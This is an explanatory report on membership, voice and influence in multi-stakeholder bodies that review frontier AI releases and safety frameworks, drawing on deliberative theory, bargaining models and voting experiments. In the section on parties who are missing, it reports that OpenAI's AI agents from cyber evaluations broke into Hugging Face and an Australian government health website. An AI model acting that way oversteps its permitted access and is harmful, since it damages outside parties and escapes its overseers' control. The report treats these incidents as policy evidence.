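# Who is included in multi-stakeholder bodies that review frontier AI releases and safety frameworks

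## What these bodies do and what it means to be included

A multi-stakeholder body is a group in which companies, civil society organisations, experts and sometimes governments jointly advise or decide on rules or conduct. Its members must come from at least two of these categories, unlike those of a trade association, which consists of firms, or an intergovernmental organisation, which consists of governments. Some multi-stakeholder bodies now write AI safety rules, some judge the safety policies that AI developers publish, and some advise on whether and how to release a new model to the public. They usually seek agreement before resorting to a vote. Critics suspect that this agreement disadvantages weaker parties and people who are not represented.

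Multi-stakeholder bodies have existed for about a century. The International Labour Organization, founded in 1919, seats delegates of workers and employers beside those of governments. The Forest Stewardship Council, which has certified timber since the 1990s, splits its members' votes equally among economic, social and environmental chambers. ICANN, the private corporation that coordinates internet domain names, brings together businesses, engineers, ordinary users and governments. With each of these bodies, it gets harder to decide who the parties are. Workers and employers have membership organisations, so a labour body can find out who speaks for them. There is no agreed list of the parties to the internet or to AI, and the founders of a new body often pick individuals first and decide later which group each one represents.

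An affected party is anyone who bears the consequences of a decision, whether or not they have a seat on the body that makes it. A consensus rule is a rule or practice under which a proposal passes only if no participating group sustains an objection. This is weaker than unanimity, because silence counts as consent and a member who objects can later drop the objection. The fallback is what happens if the body reaches no agreement. For example, the old rules may stay in force, or a regulator may intervene.

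### Frontier models, safety frameworks and release review

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The Australian government's November 2026 plans, summarised in Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), describe it as "the most sophisticated models at the cutting edge of current technological capability". The government has not yet specified which models qualify. Any such definition covers different models as the technology advances, so the list of companies under review changes too.

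A safety framework is a developer's published policy that sets levels for a dangerous capability, such as helping with cyberattacks, and promises certain safeguards once testing shows that a model has reached a level. OpenAI calls its version the Preparedness Framework. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors OpenAI's corporate restructuring, the company paused some training and testing when its model Astra approached the "critical" level for cyber operations in 2026. The campaign also points out that the framework specified no safeguards for that level, so OpenAI had to improvise them.

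California law requires large developers to have such policies. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the state's 2025 law as having companies design and disclose their own risk management while public bodies check their claims. According to the summary of that law in *SB 813* (2026), a later California statute reproduced by CalMatters, a developer must describe how it approaches incorporating "industry-consensus best practices". Those who belong to the industry consensus therefore help shape what a framework has to address, and people outside the industry do so only if they are invited.

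Release review means examining, before or after deployment, whether and how a model should be made available. A reviewer who objects to a planned release can therefore ask for a more limited one. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) describes a range of options, from letting anyone download a model to keeping its existence secret, with supervised forms of access in between. It also describes staged release, in which a developer releases successively stronger versions and studies how people use each one before releasing the next.

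Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a formal version of such a review in the summer of 2026. According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, laboratories would at first volunteer their models to a new standards body up to 30 days before release. The body would test them for cyber, biological and deception risks. Later, a model would have to pass these tests to enter the US market. The tests would have much less force in the voluntary phase, because a developer could withdraw and release its model anyway.

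### Five powers, and who pays for them

The bodies that deal with frontier AI differ most in their powers, the weakest of which is to advise. The EU's Advisory Forum, created by the AI Act, has 174 members, whom the European Commission selected from more than 700 applications. They give opinions when the Commission or the AI Board asks for them, but neither has to follow their advice.

Other bodies write standards. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations with permanent places on the Forum, draft technical standards that companies can use to show they comply with the AI Act. These standards set out in advance what developers must show about many models, without deciding anything about a particular one. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI serves a similar purpose in a different way.

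Testing a model is another separate power, because the tester produces findings and someone else decides what to do about them. According to the OpenAI Foundation, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office within the US Department of Commerce, has evaluated frontier models for capabilities relevant to national security.

A California statute, reproduced by CalMatters, requires a state agency to set up a system by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which would assess AI systems. Developers do not have to hire one. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes an earlier, stronger version of the bill, under which private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" would certify models, and certification would shield developers from civil liability. Under the enacted text, an audit only counts as relevant evidence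 in a lawsuit.

A body may also be able to block a release. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even where the company's own risk thresholds would allow it, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Fortune (2025) described the committee as a panel of four. Governments may acquire comparable powers. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that a study for California's governor recommends letting the state issue emergency shutdown orders.

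Several of these bodies are not multi-stakeholder by the definition above. The US testing centre is a government office, and OpenAI's committee consists of directors of the nonprofit that controls the company. Expert panels also fall outside the definition. The European Commission and the United Nations appoint the members of their scientific panels on AI in a personal capacity, so no member formally represents a group. Among the five examples, the large mixed forum can only advise, while the small committee of directors can stop a launch. Five cases, one for each power, are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that counting civil society seats across "AI bodies" is misleading without considering what each body can do.

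Who appoints and pays the reviewers also matters, because either can steer a body towards the interests of those it should oversee, a problem known as capture. The US government staffs and funds its own testing centre. California's agency will designate auditors, but the companies being audited may pay them at market rates, provided the fee does not depend on the result. In European standards work, national standards bodies send the experts and the experts' employers usually cover their time, which favours organisations that can spare staff. OpenAI's committee draws its members from the nonprofit's board, and the company must give the nonprofit the resources it reasonably needs, so both appointments and funding come from within OpenAI. *Not For Private Gain* found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards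 Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the three companies want to create the authority without government oversight, so it too would be started by the companies it concerns.

Under Hassabis's plan, the laboratories would fund the body, but independent experts would hold a majority on its board. Industry funding does not prove that industry controls a body, and only this body's decisions could show whether the funding or the independent majority had more influence.

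### Seat, voice and influence

A party can be included in three ways. It has a seat if it is a member, a voice if the other members hear it in discussion, and influence if it changes the result. These need separate tests because a party can have a seat without a voice, or a voice without influence.

Membership lists and appointment rules are the evidence for a seat. ECNL's *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026), an explainer from a civil society organisation with a member on the Forum, counts 36 of the 174 members as registered non-profits and concludes that only a fifth of the seats go to groups that advance rights and the public interest. The count is useful, but the conclusion goes a little further than it should. Trade associations can register as non-profits too, and an academic may care as much about rights as a campaigner does. Individuals resist sorting even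 more. Paul Christiano, who recently joined OpenAI's committee, is an adviser at the US government's testing centre, founded a nonprofit research organisation and used to work at OpenAI. He could go in any of three columns. (He has undertaken to stay out of all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations in his government role.)

Appointment rules are firmer evidence of who is included than a body's label. California's statute requires the working groups on auditing to include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. It lists consumer, labour and civil society organisations only among those the agency shall consult "as appropriate", so the agency may well invite them but does not have to.

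Assessing whether members have a voice requires minutes or recordings that show who spoke and for how long, who put items on the agenda, who had the documents in time to read them, and whether anyone took up a point after a weaker member made it. Timing alone can deprive members of a voice. ECNL reports that the Commission finished choosing the Forum's members nine months after applications closed, so the Forum missed the work on guidelines for prohibited and high-risk systems in early 2026. The delay also kept out the Forum's industry members, but it probably hurt them less, since large companies have other ways of reaching officials.

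Influence is the hardest to establish because a party had influence if the result would have been different without it, and that alternative never happened. The best evidence comes from cases where chance decided who took part. The next best comes from successive drafts that show what changed after an objection, or from pairs of similar bodies where only one includes the party. Participants' own accounts are the weakest of these. A party's agreement with the final text is poor evidence of influence, since the party may have wanted the same thing as the others. Silence is also poor evidence that a party lacked influence, because other members sometimes soften a proposal to avoid an objection they expect.

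Zico Kolter, the chair of OpenAI's committee, testified in court that the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, and that its requests for more information had delayed others. Not For Private Gain, which quotes the testimony, notes that the details of when and why are missing. The testimony is decent evidence that the committee influences the company, but it doesn't show whether users or anyone else outside OpenAI influence the committee.

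### A board of ten

A hypothetical board has to decide how many days outside testers get with a new model before its release. Five of its ten members come from AI developers and two from companies that build products on the models. A trade union, a patients' association and a consumer group have one member each. The developers want a rule they can point to in public, and they propose giving testers ten days. The product companies are content with that, but the other three members want sixty. The board decides by consensus, and if it can't agree, there is no rule and testers get zero days.

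Members can have seats and ample speaking time but no influence. The union, the patients and the consumers hold three of the ten seats, so they count as included if the test is membership. Suppose the chair also gives them half of the speaking time. They argue for giving testers sixty days, but the developers decline, and the three must choose between ten days and none. They let the draft through. Without them, the other seven members would have passed the same draft, and testers would have had the same ten days.

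If only the fallback changes, so that a regulator imposes forty-five days when the board fails to agree, the three now prefer failure to the draft. They object, and testers get forty-five days. Without them, the other seven would have passed the draft, because they prefer ten days to forty-five. The three therefore give testers thirty-five more days, though their seats and speaking time are the same as before. Under majority voting they would lose this influence, because they would be outvoted seven to three whatever the fallback.

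The example assumes that nobody bluffs. If the developers badly wanted a rule and the three could convincingly threaten to block any rule, the three might get more than ten days even from the first version of the board. Still, the example shows that judging how much influence members have requires knowing what happens when talks fail, as well as who the members are.

### Parties who are missing

Some affected parties are missing because nobody gave them a seat, even though they have organisations that could send a representative. For example, trade unions have no seat of their own on Hassabis's proposed board, which would include independent technical experts and representatives of industry, government and open-source developers. The remedy for this kind of exclusion is easy to describe. It is to add a seat and then check whether it comes with voice and influence.

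Other parties take part through a proxy. Under Delaware law, the state's Attorney General represents the beneficiaries of a nonprofit, and the Delaware Department of Justice says OpenAI's nonprofit exists to benefit "all of humanity". In that role, Attorney General Kathy Jennings negotiated the terms of OpenAI's restructuring in 2025 and secured, among other things, the committee's power to halt releases. A proxy can therefore have real influence on people's behalf, but it may not represent them faithfully. The Attorney General is elected by a state of about a million people, and the rest of humanity can't instruct her or vote her out. Judging how well a proxy represents people requires asking them what they want and comparing their answers with the proxy's positions.

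Some affected parties cannot be identified beforehand. Not For Private Gain recounts that in July 2026 OpenAI patched an internal system that its AI agents had crashed and resumed its cyber evaluations. Agents from those evaluations then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Piper Alderman reports that OpenAI agents also got into an Australian government health website. Both victims were clearly affected parties, but anyone listing stakeholders a month earlier would have had little reason to name either. A body can give a seat to a class of likely victims, such as the operators of public websites. It can also use a citizen panel, a group of ordinary people, chosen wholly or partly by lot, who deliberate on a public question. Both methods rely on proxies, so the doubt about how faithfully proxies represent affected people applies here too.

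### A question that evidence could answer

The question "Do consensus bodies exclude the weak?" cannot be answered as worded, because "exclude" could refer to seats, voice or influence, and no standard of comparison is given. A better question is whether, among parties with similar stakes in a decision, those with fewer resources affect the results of consensus-seeking bodies less than those with more, and whether that gap is wider than it would be under another procedure.

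The condition about stakes is needed because it may be fair to give more weight to a party with more to lose. The comparison with another procedure is needed because poorer groups also lose under voting and when an official decides alone after hearing from lobbyists. If they do equally badly under every procedure, consensus is not the cause. A union that loses one argument to a company may have had the worse argument, so the exclusion is systematic only if one can predict the losers from their resources before the meeting, across different bodies and subjects.

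Three findings would count against systematic exclusion. The first is that amendments from poorly funded groups survive into final texts about as often, and about as fully, as amendments from companies. The second is that adding members from affected groups shifts a body's rules towards what those groups want by as much as adding company members shifts them the other way. The third is that decisions match the wishes of absent parties, as recorded in surveys, as closely as they match the wishes of those in the room. The evidence could also be mixed. If weak parties do well where the fallback favours them and badly elsewhere, the fault would lie more with the fallback than with consensus itself.

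A group's success rate can overstate or understate its influence. A group that expects to lose may ask only for what it thinks it can get, and so have a very high success rate. The rate will be low if a group asks for everything in order to move the debate, even when it has moved it.

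## Theory: why consensus might favour the powerful, and why it might not

The most developed case for seeking agreement comes from deliberative democracy, a family of theories on which a decision is legitimate if it results from free public reasoning among equals. Its main founder, the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, described in a 1962 book how private citizens in early modern Europe began to meet and argue about public affairs, and so pressed absolutist states to justify themselves. Nancy Fraser (1990) explains in *Rethinking the Public Sphere* that, ideally, anyone could join these discussions, and speakers would set aside private interests and treat one another as peers regardless of rank. If all went well, they would reach a consensus about the common good. Habermas accepted that the discussions never fully met this ideal, mainly because most people could not join.

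The American philosopher Joshua Cohen turned the ideal into a procedure in *Deliberation and Democratic Legitimacy* (1989). Participants are free, bound only by the results of their discussion. They give reasons, and only those reasons decide whether a proposal passes. They are equal, so neither rank nor wealth affects anyone's chance to contribute. They aim for a consensus that each accepts because the reasons are persuasive. Peter's *Deliberative democracy* quotes Cohen's summary of the idea, "public argument and reasoning among equal citizens".

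Cohen wanted participants to aim for consensus, but to decide by majority vote if they couldn't find reasons that persuaded everyone. A body that lets any member block a proposal goes beyond his ideal, and an argument for aiming at consensus doesn't automatically support requiring it.

The ideal helps weaker parties in a way that ordinary bargaining doesn't, because stronger parties have to justify their proposals with reasons that others could share. On the hypothetical board of ten, the developers may want a ten-day testing period because every extra day delays revenue. They can't expect a patients' association to accept that reason, so they have to offer another, for example that testers discover nearly all serious faults within ten days. If that factual claim is false, even an association with very little money can refute it. Even insincere speakers have to propose something that fits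 the reasons they give, an effect that the political theorist Jon Elster called the "civilizing force of hypocrisy".

All of this depends on the participants being equal. In a later essay, Cohen wrote that he and Habermas had "stipulated away" inequalities of power in stating their ideals (quoted by a reader in the comments on Crooked Timber's *Josh Cohen on Deliberation and Power*, 2009). Anyone who describes an ideal has to do something like this, but the resulting description of a fair discussion gives no reason to think that a particular body holds one.

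### Talking as if everyone were equal

Fraser objects that ignoring a difference in power does not remove it. The historians she draws on found that the clubs and societies where educated men debated public affairs had their own manners and ways of speaking, which set members apart from the classes below them. These manners kept women and working people at the margins even where no rule excluded them. Her modern example is university faculty meetings, where everyone has a seat but voice and influence are unequal. Research on these meetings found that men interrupt women more than women interrupt men, that men take more and longer turns, and that participants more often ignore what women say.

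As Scudder (2015) summarises them, the political scientist Lynn Sanders and the philosopher Iris Marion Young both argue that a forum that permits only rational argument favours those in power, including white men, and shuts out groups who rely more on emotion or rhetoric. Sanders (1997) drew on studies of juries, whose deliberations often reflect gender and social biases, according to *Democratic Theory and Political Science*. She proposed making room for testimony, in which people describe their own experiences without having to show that everyone shares them.

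Suppose the patients' association tells the board that a chatbot persuaded one of its members to stop taking her medicine. The chair asks for data, the association has none, and the discussion moves on. The chair's request is reasonable because one story can't show how often a failure happens, but the story shows that the failure can happen, which the testers may not have known. A norm that admits only general claims can therefore deprive the board of information as well as being unfair to the patients.

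Young calls this internal exclusion. It happens when people take part in a discussion but the others don't take what they say seriously. In this report's terms, it denies a party voice or influence, whereas external exclusion denies it a seat. Even members who deliberate as complete equals may have no influence, because the body itself may have no power. Fraser distinguishes "weak publics", which only form opinions, from "strong publics", which also make decisions. The EU's Advisory Forum is a weak public.

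These objections also apply to the discussion before a majority vote, but they are stronger under a consensus rule. In a majority vote, a member who finds it hard to speak up can still vote against a draft, and if the ballot is secret, she doesn't have to explain why. Under a consensus rule, she has to object aloud, give a reason the others consider proper, and hold out while they press her to drop it. If she lacks the confidence or vocabulary to do that, the draft passes.

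It is less clear how much the norm of calm argument matters in bodies that deal with frontier AI. Civil society groups usually send professional advocates, who can probably argue as calmly and generally as a company's lawyers. The norm may be harder on a patient or a warehouse worker who attends in person. For professional advocates, technical language seems to be the bigger obstacle, since a developer's engineers know its model far better than anyone else present.

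Fraser also makes the stronger claim that people can deliberate as peers only once society has eliminated systematic inequality. If so, members of existing bodies can't deliberate as peers, whether they vote or seek consensus, and the claim can't help anyone choose between the two. Her more modest claim, that ignoring inequality usually helps the dominant group, is more useful because researchers can test it.

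### Whose common good?

The rule against private interests may also disadvantage weaker members. Fraser draws on the political theorist Jane Mansbridge's argument that people discuss things partly to find out what their interests are. If everyone has to speak for a single "we", weaker members may never notice that it leaves them out. An AI board might agree, for example, that everyone wants "safe and timely releases", though the union's members gain nothing from timeliness and may lose their jobs to the model. In *Social Difference as a Political Resource*, a chapter of *Inclusion and Democracy* (2000), Young also criticises the demand that citizens set aside their local loyalties and group concerns when they deliberate.

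Nobody can know before a discussion whether it will reveal a common good or a real conflict. Fraser therefore thinks we should be suspicious of any consensus among unequal parties that claims to represent the common good. That suspicion could be wrong, since the weaker members might have accepted the same text on equal terms. It would help to ask them, away from the stronger members, what they would have chosen.

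Powerful groups can also keep a subject off the agenda by calling it private. Most people once regarded domestic violence as a matter for the couple, and it took a long campaign by feminists to make it a public issue. Fraser describes a similar move in economic life, where questions about who should run a workplace become "managerial" problems for specialists. A board on frontier AI could do the same by treating release dates as a commercial matter and risk thresholds as a technical one, so that members would have an equal voice only on the remaining subjects.

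Fraser's remedy is for weaker groups to have their own forums, which she calls "subaltern counterpublics". Feminists in the late twentieth century had journals, bookshops and conferences where they coined terms such as "sexual harassment" and worked out demands that they then took to the wider public. A multi-stakeholder body could copy this on a small scale by paying for unions, patients and consumers to meet separately before each session.

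*Activist challenges to deliberative democracy* (Young, 2001) imagines an exchange between a deliberative democrat, who wants to reason with opponents, and an activist, who would rather protest outside. *Why Can't We Have It All?* (Robertson, 2001) describes the central worry as being that structural inequalities and dominant ways of thinking can distort decisions even in a genuinely inclusive setting. Adding seats would not remove this distortion. *Group Difference and Institutional Accommodation* (Drake, 2007) recounts Young's conclusion that democracy needs both deliberation and protest, although people usually can't do both at once.

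Talisse (2005), in *Deliberativist responses to activist challenges*, defends the deliberative democrat and raises challenges to activism in return. Whether a weak group should join a particular body also depends on the body's rules. If the body only advises, a group that stays out gives up a chance to persuade but keeps its freedom to denounce the result. If the body decides by consensus, the group also gives up the power to block decisions. Some theorists prefer open contestation to consensus partly because it preserves that freedom, but a group that could block a bad rule from inside may lose a lot by staying out.

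### Letting self-interest in

Deliberative democrats have accepted much of this criticism. In *The Place of Self-Interest and the Role of Power in Deliberative Democracy*, Mansbridge, Bohman, Chambers and colleagues (2010) drop the requirement that participants speak only for the common good, and allow them to state their own interests if they respect fairness and other people's rights. They also count some kinds of negotiation as deliberation, as long as nobody uses threats or other coercive power. They still regard voting and ordinary bargaining as non-deliberative, but accept them where people could justify their use to one another through deliberation.

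A negotiation can meet this standard if the parties explain the reasons for their demands. Suppose the patients ask for sixty days of testing because outside testers have to share a few accounts. The developers object because of their launch schedule. Once both sides have explained this, the developers can offer more accounts in exchange for a shorter period, and each side gets what it cares about. Under a strict ban on self-interest, the developers would have had to disguise the reason that made the solution possible.

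*Feminism, Capitalism, and Critique* (2017) says that four of Fraser's ideas are now established in deliberative theory, including the concern with inequality and the inclusion of constrained self-interest. The theorists and their critics therefore disagree less than they did in 1990. But the revised ideal still rules out coercive power, which real bodies can't easily exclude. A developer who says "we can live without an agreement" may be giving the others honest information, but the statement still puts pressure on them. How much pressure depends on what happens if the talks fail.

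### What unanimity protects

*The Calculus of Consent* (1962), by the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, gives the classic argument that unanimity protects minorities. It considers which voting rule a self-interested person would choose before knowing what issues would come up. She would weigh two things. The first is the harm she expects from decisions that others make against her wishes, which Buchanan and Tullock call "external costs". This expected harm falls as the share of members who must agree rises, and it reaches zero under unanimity because she can veto anything that would harm her. The second is the time and effort of reaching a decision, which rises steeply near unanimity because every holdout can demand a concession. She would choose the rule that minimises the sum of the two, and on most matters this will require less than unanimity.

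Consensus appeals to weak parties because it gives each of them a veto. A party can use a veto without bargaining skill, money or numbers, provided that it knows its own interests and dares to object.

However, unanimity protects people only from new decisions. If the existing rules harm them, any other party can veto a change. Suppose a developer and a public-interest group must agree on how strict a safety rule should be, on a scale from 0 to 100. The developer's ideal is 20 and the group's is 80. Each prefers whichever of two options is nearer to its ideal, and neither can offer the other anything except a change in strictness.

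Suppose the developer's ideal is 20, the group's is 80, and the fallback is 25. The developer will accept a change only to something between 15 and 25, and the group only to something above 25. No change suits both, so the rule stays at 25. With a fallback of 60, the developer would accept anything below 60, but the group would accept only something between 60 and 100, so the rule stays at 60. The same thing happens at any fallback from 20 to 80, because any change that moves the rule closer to one ideal moves it further from the other.

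With a fallback of 90, both sides think the rule is too strict. The group's ideal is 80, so it will accept anything from 70 to 90. The developer prefers anything lower than 90 in that range, so they can agree on any of it. They will probably settle between 70 and 80, since both gain from coming down to 80 and disagree only about going lower. Even 70, the best deal the developer can get, is 50 points from its ideal.

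Adding a third member whose ideal is 50 does not change what the body can agree on by consensus from these three fallbacks. Under majority voting, however, 50 beats every alternative, because the developer and the new member would vote against anything stricter, and the group and the new member would vote against anything laxer.

| Fallback | Result under consensus | Result under majority voting |
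|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | 50 |
| 60 | 60 | 50 |
| 90 | Between 70 and 90 | 50 |

The public-interest group does better under consensus whenever the fallback is above 50 and worse whenever it is below 50. The consensus rule and the members are the same in every row. Consensus protects the fallback, so it helps whichever party the fallback suits. In the voluntary phase of Hassabis's plan, for example, that party is the developer. If the law kept a model off the market until the reviewers agreed to its release, consensus would favour caution.

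Buchanan and Tullock would object that real parties can trade. If the fallback is 25, the group might get the developer to accept 30 by backing a different measure that the developer wants. Trades like this make consensus less rigid, but the group needs something to offer, and a poorly funded group may have little except a promise to withhold public criticism. Trading therefore lets unequal resources affect the outcome, which consensus had seemed to prevent.

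The fallback can also change without anyone deciding that it should. In 1975, the political scientist Douglas Rae described a similar problem, which he called "utility drift". Circumstances make some people worse off under the old rules, and a unanimity requirement then prevents a remedy. Suppose the board's rule requires tests for a list of dangerous capabilities and has a strictness of 60. New models gain capabilities that are not on the list, so the rule's effective strictness falls to 40. The group wants to update the list, but the developer prefers 40 to 60 and can block the update. Since frontier models change quickly, a rule that protected the public when the board adopted it may soon stop doing so.

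### Who turns up

The discussion so far has assumed that every party has a seat. The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why many groups never get one. People who would all benefit from a common goal may still do nothing to achieve it, because each of them enjoys the benefit whether or not they helped. The problem is worse in large groups, where one person's contribution makes hardly any difference.

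Suppose a proposed rule would cost a million people $10 each, while the alternative would cost one firm $5 million. Taking part in the negotiations costs $50,000, mostly in salaries and travel. Together, the people have $10 million at stake, twice as much as the firm, but no individual would pay $50,000 to save $10, even if success were certain. The firm's stake is 100 times the cost of taking part, so it gains on average if its presence raises its chance of winning by more than one percentage point.

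Together, the million people could easily afford a representative for five cents each. But someone has to collect the money, which may cost more than five cents a person, and each person can reason that their own five cents won't decide whether the seat gets funded. If 5,000 of them each paid the full $10, they would raise just enough for the seat, and the other 995,000 would benefit for free. If everyone waits for others to pay, the million people will have no representative at the meeting and the firm will.

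A consensus rule won't help the million people in this story, because only someone who attends can object. This is true even if the body's chair sent an open invitation and the discussion is completely fair to everyone present. Olson named consumers and taxpayers among the groups that have common interests but no strong organisation to pursue them. The users of AI systems, and people who lose a little privacy or income to them, are in much the same position.

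Some large groups do organise. Olson argued that they do so by offering members something outsiders can't get, such as a union's legal help, and that they lobby on the side. He conceded that his theory was less helpful for philanthropic and religious organisations, whose supporters may give without expecting anything in return. This exception is important for AI because donors and foundations can pay for advocates whom the affected people would never fund themselves. The advocates may then pursue the donors' concerns, which may differ from those of the million people with $10 at stake.

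The same firm would attend and the same people would be absent under any other procedure. But a consensus rule can make the result worse for those who are absent, because the participants may call a text unanimous when the people who would have objected were not there.

### Whether members share what they know

Members of a reviewing body often have private information, such as their own test results, and good decisions depend on their sharing it honestly. Austen-Smith and Feddersen (2005) use a model of a jury to conclude that a veto makes honesty harder, even though people with a veto might seem to have less to fear. Their paper, *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty and Voting Rules*, was published in the *American Political Science Review* in 2006.

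Three jurors must decide whether a defendant is guilty, and before the trial guilt and innocence are equally likely. Each juror privately sees one piece of evidence, which is right with probability p > 1/2. A cautious juror wants to convict only if all three pieces of evidence point to guilt, while a ready juror wants to convict if at least one does. Jurors know their own type but not the others'. They first report their evidence in a non-binding straw poll and then vote. Under the unanimity rule, the jury convicts only if all three vote to convict, and otherwise acquits.

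Under unanimity, if the other two jurors report truthfully, a ready juror whose own evidence points to innocence can gain by falsely reporting evidence of guilt, and she risks nothing. Her report changes the verdict only if the others both have evidence of guilt and at least one of them is cautious. In that case she wants a conviction, and the false report secures one. If the others turn out to have evidence of innocence instead, she can still vote to acquit, and her vote alone is enough.

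Majority rule removes this safety net. A lie still helps her if the other two are cautious and both have evidence of guilt. But if both are ready jurors with evidence of innocence, her false report makes them convict a defendant whom all three would want to acquit, and her own vote can't stop them. If q is the probability that a juror is cautious, she does best to tell the truth when

((1 − q) / q)² ≥ p(1 − p) / ((1 − p)³ + p³).

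If the evidence is right 80% of the time and the two types are equally common, the left side is 1 and the right side is about 0.31, so she does better by being honest. Under majority rule, a lie helps her in 4% of cases and backfires in 13%, whereas under unanimity it helps her in 12% of cases and never backfires.

Austen-Smith and Feddersen prove that a unanimity rule allows complete honesty only if everyone knows that all members would always agree once they had shared their information. A body of developers and public-interest groups doesn't meet that condition. If every member of a release board had to approve, a member keen to release would have reason to withhold a worrying test result, since she could still vote no if the others' results were worse.

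Whether members know one another's biases also affects how honest they are. Peter Coughlan showed in 2000 that if jurors know one another's biases and those biases differ, no voting rule will make them all fully honest. Austen-Smith and Feddersen conclude that a body may get less information from its members if it makes them declare their biases before speaking. This conflicts with Fraser's advice to bring inequalities and interests into the open. It is also awkward for AI bodies, where everyone knows roughly what a developer wants even without a declaration.

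The jurors in this model can only assert what they have seen. When game theorists let members produce evidence that the others can check, they found the reverse, with unanimity doing better than any other rule and uncertainty about biases hindering sharing. A plausible reason is that when a member fails to produce a test report, the others suspect that the results were bad, and any one of them can refuse to go ahead. A consensus body should therefore work much better if its members can inspect logs and repeat tests than if they must rely on a developer's summary.

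Members who are honest may still not be believed. *Interests, Information and Minority Influence in Deliberation* (Myers, 2012) argues that whether people can share information depends on whether their interests put them in the majority or the minority. If the union reports a dangerous failure, developers who know that it wants a longer delay may assume that it is exaggerating. The union can then speak truthfully and still have no influence. Checkable evidence should help here as well.

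### What each theory predicts

These theories predict different results if a body starts covering the $50,000 cost of taking part and changes nothing else. Olson's theory implies that membership should broaden, mainly to large groups whose members each have a little to lose. If Fraser, Sanders and Young are right, the newcomers will still speak less than the companies do, and other members will take up fewer of their points. The fallback argument implies that rules won't get stricter under consensus, however well the newcomers argue, as long as a developer prefers the fallback to anything stricter.

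If the fallback argument is right, a body that keeps its members and changes only its fallback should reach very different results. The results should hardly change if members decide purely on the merits, as Cohen's ideal requires, because the reasons for and against a rule have not changed. Another test is to have different people make the same argument. Under the deliberative ideal, it should be equally persuasive whoever makes it, but the critics expect it to persuade less when a lower-status member makes it.

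The critics also predict that weaker parties will gain if a body accepts personal testimony, allows talk of self-interest and lets them meet separately beforehand. The simple bargaining example gives no reason to expect this, because both parties in it already know what they want and aren't afraid to object. If separate meetings do change results, some weak parties were probably consenting to drafts they would have been better off blocking.

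Consensus should also make weak parties better at removing clauses than at adding them. If a draft would leave them worse off than the fallback, they should often be able to get the offending clause removed. But they should rarely be able to add a clause that leaves a stronger party worse off than the fallback, unless they have something to trade for it. Researchers can check this by counting deletions and additions separately in successive drafts, since a single success rate would hide the difference.

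Replacing consensus with majority voting should help a public-interest group where the rule that applies when members can't agree is lax and most members want something stricter, and hurt it where that rule is already strict. The change should also make members more likely to report unfavourable results if nobody can check what they say, and less likely if other members can.

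## Experiments on who speaks and who is heeded

Fraser, Sanders and Young expect lower-status members to speak less than others. A unanimity rule, which gives every member a veto, might make this worse, because an objector has to hold out, or better, because the others need her agreement. It is hard to tell which from real committees, since those that choose unanimity probably differ from the others in many ways. Researchers can avoid this problem in an experiment by assigning the rule at random.

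In *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation*, Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker (2012) ran an experiment with 470 people in 94 groups of five. They recruited students and other residents at two sites in the United States and randomly assigned them to groups with anywhere from zero to five women. A roll of the dice decided whether each group would use majority or unanimous rule. Members knew they would later earn money by doing a task, and they had to choose the "most just" way to share the group's earnings. They could, for example, let everyone keep what they earned, guarantee a minimum income, or divide the total equally. They talked for about 25 minutes on average, then voted by secret ballot. The researchers recorded each person on a separate audio track and measured how long each one spoke.

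If all five members spoke equally, each would take 20% of the time. These are the average shares in the mixed groups:

| Women in the group | Majority rule: average woman | Majority rule: average man | Unanimity: average woman | Unanimity: average man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 21.8% | 17.9% | 20.5% |
| 2 | 16.6% | 22.2% | 17.6% | 21.6% |
| 3 | 16.3% | 25.5% | 17.3% | 24.0% |
| 4 | 20.4% | 18.3% | 17.8% | 28.9% |

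Under majority rule, a woman alone with four men spoke for 13% of the time, less than an equal share of 20%. Under unanimity she spoke for almost 18%, and the remaining gap could be due to chance. Having more women in the group helped them only under majority rule, and even then they spoke as much as the men only when they were four of the five members. Under unanimity the gap widened as the number of women rose, and a man alone with four women spoke for 29% of the time.

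Karpowitz and colleagues think that unanimity helps a small minority because the group can't decide without each member's vote, so everyone is expected to contribute. Under majority rule, a group can ignore the members it doesn't need. The expectation helps both men and women when they are few. Under unanimity, a lone woman came close to an equal share of the speaking time, while a lone man took more than an equal share. The researchers suggest one possible explanation, which is that women understood the rule as a reason to say at least something and men as a reason to say as much as they could.

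The table shows that under unanimity, the average woman's share stayed between 17.3% and 17.9%, slightly below an equal share, however many women were in the group. The men divided the rest, so when there was only one man, he got all of it. In groups with four women, the women would have spoken more under majority rule.

The pattern remained after the researchers controlled for whether someone else had already made a woman's point and for differing views about redistribution, either of which might have explained why women spoke less. Individual figures in the table are less reliable, because each comes from only six to ten groups. The researchers also used one-tailed tests, which can detect only gaps that favour men and make those gaps more likely to count as significant. The trend across all the mixed groups is better evidence. Each additional woman narrowed the gap by about four percentage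 points under majority rule and widened it by about three under unanimity.

### From speaking to influence

After voting, each member privately named the person who had been most influential. Where women were the minority, a woman was named most often, alone or tied, in 13% of groups under majority rule and 25% under unanimity. Where women were the majority, the figures were 73% and 53%. Under majority rule, the only woman in a group was never the person named most often. The researchers estimate that differences in speaking time account for 59% of the combined effect of the decision rule and the number of women on the gender gap in perceived influence.

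In *Gender Inequality in Deliberation*, Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Oliphant examined interruptions, which can be positive (supporting the speaker) or negative (cutting her off). In groups with few women and majority rule, the negative interruptions women received outweighed the positive ones, and these women then lost influence, both in their own view and in the view of others. Positive interruptions outweighed negative ones when groups had many women or required unanimity.

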